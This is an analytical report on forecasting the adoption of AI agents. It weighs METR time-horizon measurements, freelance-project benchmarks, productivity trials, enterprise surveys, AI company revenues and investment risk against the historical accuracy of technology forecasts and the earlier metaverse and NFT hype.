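Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. One task that takes people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is rewriting part of a financial program to run on graphics chips without losing any of its functions.

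| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1 hour |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The week is presumably the task length at 50% success (the "50% horizon"), METR's usual standard. GPT-5's 80% horizon, noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's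 was about a twelfth. The same proportions would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at roughly three to seven hours.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons suggests how agents fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. In that model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 have much wider gaps, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for a business than a 50% chance of success on every task, because the business can learn which tasks to give to agents.

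The exact horizons are uncertain, especially the long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes that set as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could already do most of it. The November update added longer tasks, but METR mostly had to estimate how long they would take people.

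METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human task times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than these errors do. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

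Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though the chart shows both as a tenfold gain. This weakens the argument that the trend is just easy early progress, because agents have since passed through the harder range and continued to improve.

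### Freelance projects

METR's standard tasks are mostly automatically marked programming tasks, so they don't show whether agents can do other paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Each agent received the original brief and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

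In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents delivered corrupt files, left out parts of the job, or produced amateurish work. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

A rise like this can suddenly change a client's decision. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and trying an agent first costs $40, mostly for someone's time to check the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. At a 2.5% success rate, the client spends $235 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the average falls to $157. The break-even point is 20%, which the best models passed only this year. Although these prices are invented, they show how adoption could stay near zero through years of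 improvement and then rise sharply within a year.

The index is good evidence against the claim that agents have improved only at code. But a client would still prefer the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. The index excludes teamwork and work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring.

### How much faster agents make programmers

A high score does not guarantee that a tool saves time, and users can be wrong about whether it does. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, is the best-known demonstration. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and the programmers recorded how long each task took.

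The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers knew their own code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they rejected or rewrote much of what it produced. The result is out of date, because the tools were from early 2025, before most coding agents could handle a whole task. But if people can finish dozens of tasks and still be wrong about whether a tool helped, surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings are weak evidence.

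METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures were probably too low because the trial missed the people and tasks likely to show the largest gains. Some programmers refused to join because they would have to do part of their work without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR decided to redesign the trial.

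That refusal is evidence about demand. Two people quit the headset study because they could not stand using the technology, whereas METR lost participants who did not want to give up AI. Wanting a tool does not prove that it saves time, as the first trial showed, but an adoption forecast depends at least as much on whether people want the tool as on whether it saves them time.

### Messy work, selected tasks and rare errors

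Agents do much worse on the ordinary work of a company than on test tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. They finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. OpenAI's best public model has a similar success rate on METR tasks that are about a week long, more than ten times the length.

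Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to make the sceptical case. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's, where the horizon is about nine minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible. Employees may also hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Neither seems likely to explain a factor of 30, so METR's horizon probably greatly overstates the length of job an agent can take over at work.

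METR gives some of the reasons. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Agents also score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program marks it.

The November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing tests, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly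 Hong tried six models on the everyday tasks of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met its standard for an employee.

Rare but expensive mistakes are also easy to miss in an average score. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and saves $5 on each, but every mistake costs $1,000. At 99% accuracy it makes ten mistakes and loses the company $5,000. At 99.9% it makes one and saves $4,000. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a rough estimate of half a minute, compared with more than two hours at 50%. This gap helps explain why a company might trust an agent to draft a payment long before letting it send one.

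### Comparable measures for the metaverse and NFTs

The metaverse's promoters could point to steadily improving hardware. The Oculus Rift headset of 2016 had about 2.6 million pixels and the Quest 3 of 2023 about 9 million, growth of roughly 20% a year. However, a sharper picture does not necessarily prevent headaches, and pixel counts do not measure how well people can work in a headset. A closer equivalent to the time horizon would be the number of hours that most people can work in a headset before they do worse than at a desk, remeasured for each new model. Biener and colleagues published their data partly so that others could repeat the study, and forecasters would have learned much more from a series of such results than they did from sales targets.

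A rising capability score would have meant less for NFTs, because the doubt was about demand rather than whether the software worked. Issuing a token did become cheaper after 2021, but trading volume, the figure promoters quoted most, collapsed.

Every project in the Remote Labor Index had a paying client before an agent attempted it, so there is known demand for the work, whereas forecasters of virtual offices had to guess whether people would want them. Anyone forecasting that agents will take over freelance animation still has to predict prices, trust and the cost of checking the work.

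## Use, spending and revenue

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in more than $25 billion a quarter, although most organisations had not deployed an AI agent and few could show that AI had raised their profits. This is possible because a few heavy users can produce a lot of revenue, while a survey counts each organisation once, however much it spends.

### How many organisations use agents

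Estimates of how many organisations use agents vary mainly because researchers ask different people different questions. Gartner asked technology executives whether their organisations had deployed agents, but its public summary does not give the number of respondents or the date. A September release, Gartner (2026), covers all kinds of AI. Two Gartner releases from autumn 2025 reported on leaders who run business applications (Gartner, 2025) and leaders in marketing technology (Gartner, 2025). The accounting and consulting firm PwC asked chief executives how AI had affected their revenue and costs over the past year (*29th Global CEO Survey*, 2026).

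| Who answered | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology executives | Published 2026 | Has deployed AI agents | 17% |
| 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million | January–April 2026 | Has scaled AI across several business units, or puts AI first | 22% |
| IT application leaders | Published September 2025 | Is considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
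| Marketing technology leaders | Published October 2025 | Is piloting agents or already using them | 81% |
| 4,454 chief executives | Autumn 2025 | AI has both raised revenue and cut costs | 12% |

Gartner published the 15% and 81% figures a month apart. The 81% includes marketing leaders who were only running trials, whereas the 15% covers only "fully autonomous" agents, which excludes the many agents that ask a person to approve their actions. Of the marketing leaders who had agents in trials or in use, 45% said that their suppliers' agents did not perform as promised.

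Differences in survey wording can make a trend appear to reverse. In Gartner (2022), a third of organisations were applying AI across several business units, compared with 22% in 2026. Organisations have almost certainly not cut back on AI since 2022. The 2026 figure covers only those that had scaled it "successfully", and the two samples probably differed.

Few organisations report large financial gains from AI. In PwC's survey, 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from it. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 13% of chief information officers said AI had brought significant or transformational value, and about one use in five succeeded. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) gives the lowest figure, with 3% meeting their goals for productivity and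 savings. That figure depends on how ambitious the goals were, so a company that hoped for a 30% saving and got 15% would count as a failure.

Individuals are much more positive than their employers. *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* (Blake, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from August 2026 in which 80% of individuals reported productivity gains but only 6% of companies qualified as high performers. Some of those individuals may be wrong, as the programmers in METR's first trial were. Others may save an hour a day without improving the company's financial results, because nobody has reorganised the work to use the time saved. Gartner (2026) notes that organisations mostly choose small projects with incremental benefits, whose value is hard to prove.

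Many trials also stop before anyone relies on them. State of AI, a website that summarises analysts' research, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of 3,235 people in which only a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into regular use. A pilot can now cost little more than a few subscriptions, so abandoning one may not waste much money.

In Gartner's September survey, writing code was the only use of AI in IT that ranked in the top three both for how often leaders pursued it and for reports of positive returns.

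Official surveys may miss some use of agents. In *Yes the hype may burst, the future though is agentic*, dselz (2026) argues that employees install agents without asking the IT department. After less than a week of looking, a security firm found staff using the agent OpenClaw in 22% of its customers' organisations. dselz advises a company that sells services around OpenClaw, and the 22% includes organisations where only one employee used it. Even so, an executive who says that her organisation has not deployed agents may not know that employees are using them.

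Spending is a worse measure of use than any of these surveys. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that worldwide AI spending would reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, but suppliers account for much of that by building data centres for customers they hope to have. Among buyers, 85% of the leaders in the September release planned to increase their spending in 2026, and roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their departments had spent on AI the year before.

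### Why plans overstate later use

In the survey that found 17% of organisations using agents, another 42% expected to deploy them within a year and 22% in the year after that. If they all did, 81% of the organisations would be using agents within two years.

Companies usually carry out plans of this kind only in part. An executive who says in a survey that her company will deploy agents commits no money, and she may not yet have consulted the lawyers, the security team or the staff who would have to use the agents. She may also be reluctant to admit that she has no plan for a widely discussed technology. The errors mostly overstate future adoption, because when 64% of organisations have plans and only 19% do not, many more can drop a plan than can adopt agents without one.

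Drawing mainly on studies of personal behaviour such as exercise, Sheeran and Webb estimated in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) that people carry out about half of their intentions. If companies are similar, and one in ten of those without a plan adopts agents anyway, about 51% will have deployed them after two years. That is far below 81% but still three times the starting level.

Executives' plans for agents probably deserve more trust than their 2022 expectations for the metaverse, because most executives can already see an agent in use at their own company.

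### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in documents that Fortune (2026) describes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 45% in that quarter, after growing 143% in the previous one.

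OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its growth then seems to have stopped. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. The report partly attributes this to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

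Two flat months at one company, OpenAI, are weak evidence that demand for AI has stalled. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50% in the quarter before, and Forlini mentions signs that Google was taking customers from its rivals. The flat months are better evidence that customers switch easily, which matters when forecasting a single company's profits.

"Annualised revenue" figures also need to be read with care. The usual method scales revenue from a short period up to a year, so a company that earned $4 billion in November would report $48 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. Landymore (2026) says in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, which would make the figure partly a forecast.

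Anthropic's annualised revenue figures are fairly consistent with its sales of $11.5 billion for April to June 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives $30 billion for April and more than $47 billion soon afterwards, or about $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion a month. If those were April's and May's sales, June's must have been about $5.1 billion to reach the quarterly total, which fits the trend.

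The two companies' revenue totals are not directly comparable because the companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30, the AI company can report either $100 of revenue and a $30 cost (gross accounting) or $70 of revenue (net accounting). The profit is the same, but reported revenue is 43% higher under gross accounting.

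In September 2026 many outlets gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that this figure had been adjusted upwards from $50 billion to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. AI companies' shares fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualised by multiplying by four, was about $67 billion. The two companies were therefore roughly level when partner sales were counted in full, but comparing Anthropic's $67 billion with OpenAI's unadjusted $50 billion would make Anthropic seem a third larger.

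Only part of this money comes from agents. The best separate figure is for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Futurum Group puts its annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

The true share from agents is probably higher than 18%, because other companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models. They pay Anthropic by the amount of text the models process, and those payments don't count as Claude Code revenue. OpenAI's total revenue includes advertising and chatbot subscriptions, so it is a poorer guide to demand for agents.

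### Whether the revenue shows real demand

NFT trading volume collapsed partly because buyers had hoped to resell at a higher price. Customers of AI companies can't resell their past use of a service such as a coding agent. Speculation in AI affects share prices much more than the companies' revenue.

Customers who keep paying after trying a product are good evidence of demand. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. That is very high, but it doesn't measure how many customers left. If ten customers each spent $1 million last year, and five quit while the other five now spend $18 million each, retention is still 900%. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company relies heavily on programming, so its revenue would be hurt if that market stopped growing.

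Low prices can also make demand look stronger than it is, because some customers would not buy at a price that covered costs. There is more reason to suspect this of OpenAI than of Anthropic. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, while The Next Web gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. By either figure, OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in. Much of that spending pays for research and for training future models, so the loss does not prove that OpenAI sells its current models below cost.

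Anthropic's accounts are harder to dismiss. Citing the company's share-listing documents, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that its revenue now exceeds its computing costs. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion of investors' money in total. Reality Labs has lost about nine times as much since late 2020.

Money circulates between AI companies and their suppliers, which is a more serious complication. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, according to inter.capital. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists, among Anthropic's purchases, a deal of nearly $100 billion for Amazon's chips and payments of $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX.

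Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of extra sales although no outside customer has bought anything. The AI developer's revenue has not changed. Circular funding therefore casts doubt mainly on the sales of chip makers and cloud companies, and much less on the $16.8 billion that Anthropic's customers paid. But some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and they might buy less if investors stopped funding them.

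Even with these deductions, AI has earned far more than the metaverse or NFTs had at a similar age. Four years after Facebook became Meta, Reality Labs' revenue was $2.21 billion a year. Four years after the 2021 boom, NFT sales were $5.6 billion a year, most of it from owners reselling to one another. Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion in one quarter. Within a year of its public launch, Claude Code alone was earning at a higher annual rate than Reality Labs. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody wants AI products, though sceptics can still argue that AI companies will miss their targets.

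### AI as normal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, restate their view that a long chain of causes separates a more capable AI from its effects on society. Researchers develop a method, companies make products from it, people find out which tasks suit the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. In their view, benefits and harms arise mostly in the later steps, which better models do little to speed up, so capable systems can coexist with modest results.

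*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories so each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work needed it. A company that gives its staff an agent but keeps every form, meeting and approval is like a factory that has only replaced its steam engine.

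Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they still consider it important and expect it to have effects that nobody can predict. They argue that their view would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, an agent that can write a perfect contract still needs someone with the authority to sign it.

Data on companies' results mostly fit this account. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at almost 6,000 firms in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026)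 cites OpenAI research that found no correlation between how much companies used AI and their revenue per employee.

The effect on total output is small largely because AI still accounts for a small share of working time. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated that US workers used generative AI during 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. If AI cuts the time for that work by a quarter, the saving is about 1.4% of all hours. Even if the share has tripled since, the saving would be just over 4%, spread across several years of economic growth. Data centre construction is easier to see in the statistics, and it adds to output whether or not the computers are used. Hong reports that data centres made up nearly 46% of private office construction in the United States in 2025, up from less than 5% a decade earlier.

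Employment data are less uniform. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. An average across whole firms could easily hide such a change.

Critics reply that people are adopting AI unusually fast. An earlier study by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that almost 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI within two years of its first popular product, about twice the internet's share at the same stage. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures include people who ask a chatbot one question a month. The same study, which they cite, estimated that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. People also needed no new equipment to try a chatbot, whereas early internet users had to buy a computer and a modem.

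That answer was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Customers multiplied their spending with Anthropic fifteenfold in a year, which occasional questions would not explain, and programmers went from trying agents to depending on them in about two years. In other fields, the survey evidence still supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A forecaster could reasonably expect adoption to take a few years where software can check the work and workers choose their own tools, and much longer where a hospital or a bank has to redesign its procedures.

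Their theory is difficult to refute, and they acknowledge that it makes "a very weak claim" about causes and does not depend on any particular outcome. It can be tested only if someone specifies how fast change should happen. For example, if most firms in a 2029 repeat of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported large effects on productivity, the comparison with electricity would look poor.

### How investors can lose money on a technology that works

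The people who paid for the data centres could lose a lot of money even if demand for agents keeps growing. In October, Gartner (2026) estimated that over $3.5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure was at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. Impairment means a company lowers an asset's recorded value because it no longer expects the asset to earn enough to justify that value.

Gartner estimates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Hong reports that Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Much of what customers pay for AI goes to the companies that sell applications and models, and no more than 30% counts towards the buildings and chips.

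The estimate is itself a forecast, and both its spending and revenue figures could be wrong. It assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, but they would probably slow down if revenue were disappointing. A lower required return would also shrink the gap. Even so, revenue could be double what Gartner expects and still fall $1.3 trillion short. Gartner expects owners to reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so it is predicting a delay rather than a permanent lack of demand.

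For an investor, a delay can be as bad as a failure. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip that lasts five years and expects it to earn $8,300 a year after running costs, a return of about 12%. If demand arrives two years late and the chip earns half as much until then, the return falls to about 3%. A company that borrowed the money at 8% loses money on the purchase, even though its demand forecast was correct from the third year on. Unlike the railways in Perez's history, chips become obsolete while their owners wait for customers.

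Shareholders can lose money even if Anthropic's revenue grows. Landymore reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Forlini reports that its shares have since risen 45%. The company is therefore worth about 32 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If revenue doubled but investors valued the company at only 10 times revenue, the shares would fall by 38%.

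The losses would fall unevenly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have other profitable businesses, while neoclouds, smaller companies that only rent out AI computers, must soon earn a return to stay in business. Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell 12% the day after Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate, when markets were also reacting to the report about OpenAI's revenue. In *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026), Gartner analyst Will Sommer says that the companies trying to supply every layer of the technology cannot all do so.

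If losses made investors less willing to fund AI developers, the developers might raise prices or withdraw models. Gartner advises companies that build products on AI to plan for both. According to The Stack, the ratings agency S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 to one level above junk, and warned that demand for Oracle's data centres could reverse if leading AI developers cannot raise outside money. Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, many times its present revenue. Adoption forecasts that assume today's prices therefore depend partly on investors continuing to fund developers.

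## How older technology forecasts have scored

Most forecasts about AI agents are too recent to score, but researchers have graded several large collections of older technology forecasts, some from as early as the 1940s. Their reported success rates range from 3% to 89%. Much of that range comes from disagreement about what counts as a success, though some subjects were also easier to predict than others.

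### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, researchers at the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had appeared by then.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently graded each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The best forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and the pervasive business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear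 explosives for mining. The experts disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or less in the other eight fields, which included defence, materials and health. Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, which anyone could see in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

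When a technology improves steadily, a forecaster can get the rate badly wrong and still be right about the outcome. Suppose a computer cost $1 million in 1967. The same computing power would cost about $11 in 2000 if its price halved every two years, and about $490 if it halved every three. Ordinary businesses could afford either price. Human hibernation had no comparable record of progress, so Kahn and Wiener had nothing to extrapolate.

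### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each innovation on their list, a responsible person could be found who would argue that it was very likely. They added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations would arrive, they expected about twice as many as arrived.

Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker, that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a good chance. Muehlhauser doubts this because their book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Each innovation on the main list would need a probability above 83% to be more likely than that.

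The forecasters were overconfident even on the weaker reading. If they gave 92 of the innovations a 75% chance and the other eight a 50% chance, they would have expected 73 to arrive.

Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book did not try to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book and not to the lists, since the lists read like predictions. Karnofsky (2022) argues in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* that forecasters of that period were often too confident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. On that view, a reader should still have used Kahn and Wiener's list but given its predictions lower probabilities than they did.

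### Wrong about the event or wrong about the date

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used about 300 forecasts to measure how early or late predicted events came, which Albright's experts did not do. It counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait, meaning a delay factor between 0.7 and 1.3. An event predicted to be ten years away could therefore come up to three years early or late.

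Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) give the accuracy rates as 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Predicted events happened early about as often as late.

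Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. The 769 forecasts came from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies. Mullins could check 435 of them, and about 35% of those succeeded.

| Group of forecasts | Number checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Method: extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% |
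| Method: judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Method: models | 109 | 38% |
| Method: scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Method: asking experts | 61 | 16% |
| Subject: population | 135 | 41% |
| Subject: technology | 128 | 37% |
| Subject: the economy | 91 | 18% |

Economic forecasts did significantly worse than the rest, which fits the argument that more things must go right for an economic claim to come true than for a capability claim. However, most of these forecasts were about national economies, and few resemble a company's revenue target.

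The differences between methods are harder to interpret, because different methods tended to be used for different subjects. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by RAND, a research institute. Forecasts based on measured trends came from only three documents, and their success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space.

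Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, found that predicted events came early about as often as late. This finding leaves out every forecast whose event never came, because a timing error can be measured only for an event that has happened. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the common belief that technology always arrives later than people promise.

Mullins's figures give a rough idea of how many forecasts were wrong only about timing. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 152 succeeded and another 84 or so came true at the wrong time. Mullins has no date for the event in the remaining 187. Forecasts whose event had apparently not happened at all therefore outnumbered those wrong only about timing by about two to one. Some of the 187 predicted that things would stay as they were, and nobody looked for a later date for those. Even so, correcting every predicted date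 would have turned only a minority of the failures into successes.

The two studies had different results on how well experts predict whether something will happen. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, about a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from measured trends. When events predicted by experts did happen, they happened on average about six years earlier than predicted.

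The two studies also disagree about long-range forecasts. The technology forecasts in Mullins's study all looked at least ten years ahead, and 37% of them succeeded. In Fye and colleagues' study, 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Both studies came from the same firm and used the same rule, so the choice of documents can evidently change the result more than twofold.

Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time in the study's statistical analysis, while a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. This was not significantly worse than guessing, but it does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat a random guess. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the study, did not find the random-guess comparison convincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

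It also objected that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year. One 1972 forecast in the collection was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2006. As a claim about the level in 2000, the forecast was wrong, though only by about 3%. Under the 30% rule it counts as a success, because the rule allows an error of about eight years for a forecast made 28 years ahead.

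### Military technology

Kott and Perconti report the highest forecast accuracy of any large study. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 or a few years later from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, scoring the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

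The figure rises to 81% under a looser measure that counts every forecast that was at least half true, and to 89% under one that counts every forecast that pointed to a promising area of research, even if nobody had yet built the system.

Forecasts about sensing, communication, cyber warfare and command scored 0.87 on average. Those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, and those about weapons fired at a visible target averaged only 0.50. This matches Albright's finding that information technology was easier to predict, although Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious.

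Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had demonstrated a finished system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, whether or not armies had bought it. They did not require adoption because it depends on wars and budgets as well as on the technology. Their score of 0.76 therefore measures the accuracy of claims about capability.

The same test would give very generous scores to forecasts about the metaverse. Companies already sold software for holding meetings as avatars in 2021, so a forecast that such meetings would be possible by 2024 would score 1. But Bill Gates was wrong when he predicted that most virtual meetings would take place that way.

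Kott and Perconti also rewrote cautious forecasts as firm ones, so "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". This probably lowered the score, since some of the original statements could hardly have been wrong. But they also left out forecasts too vague to assess, and the army's own scientists did the grading, both of which may have raised the score.

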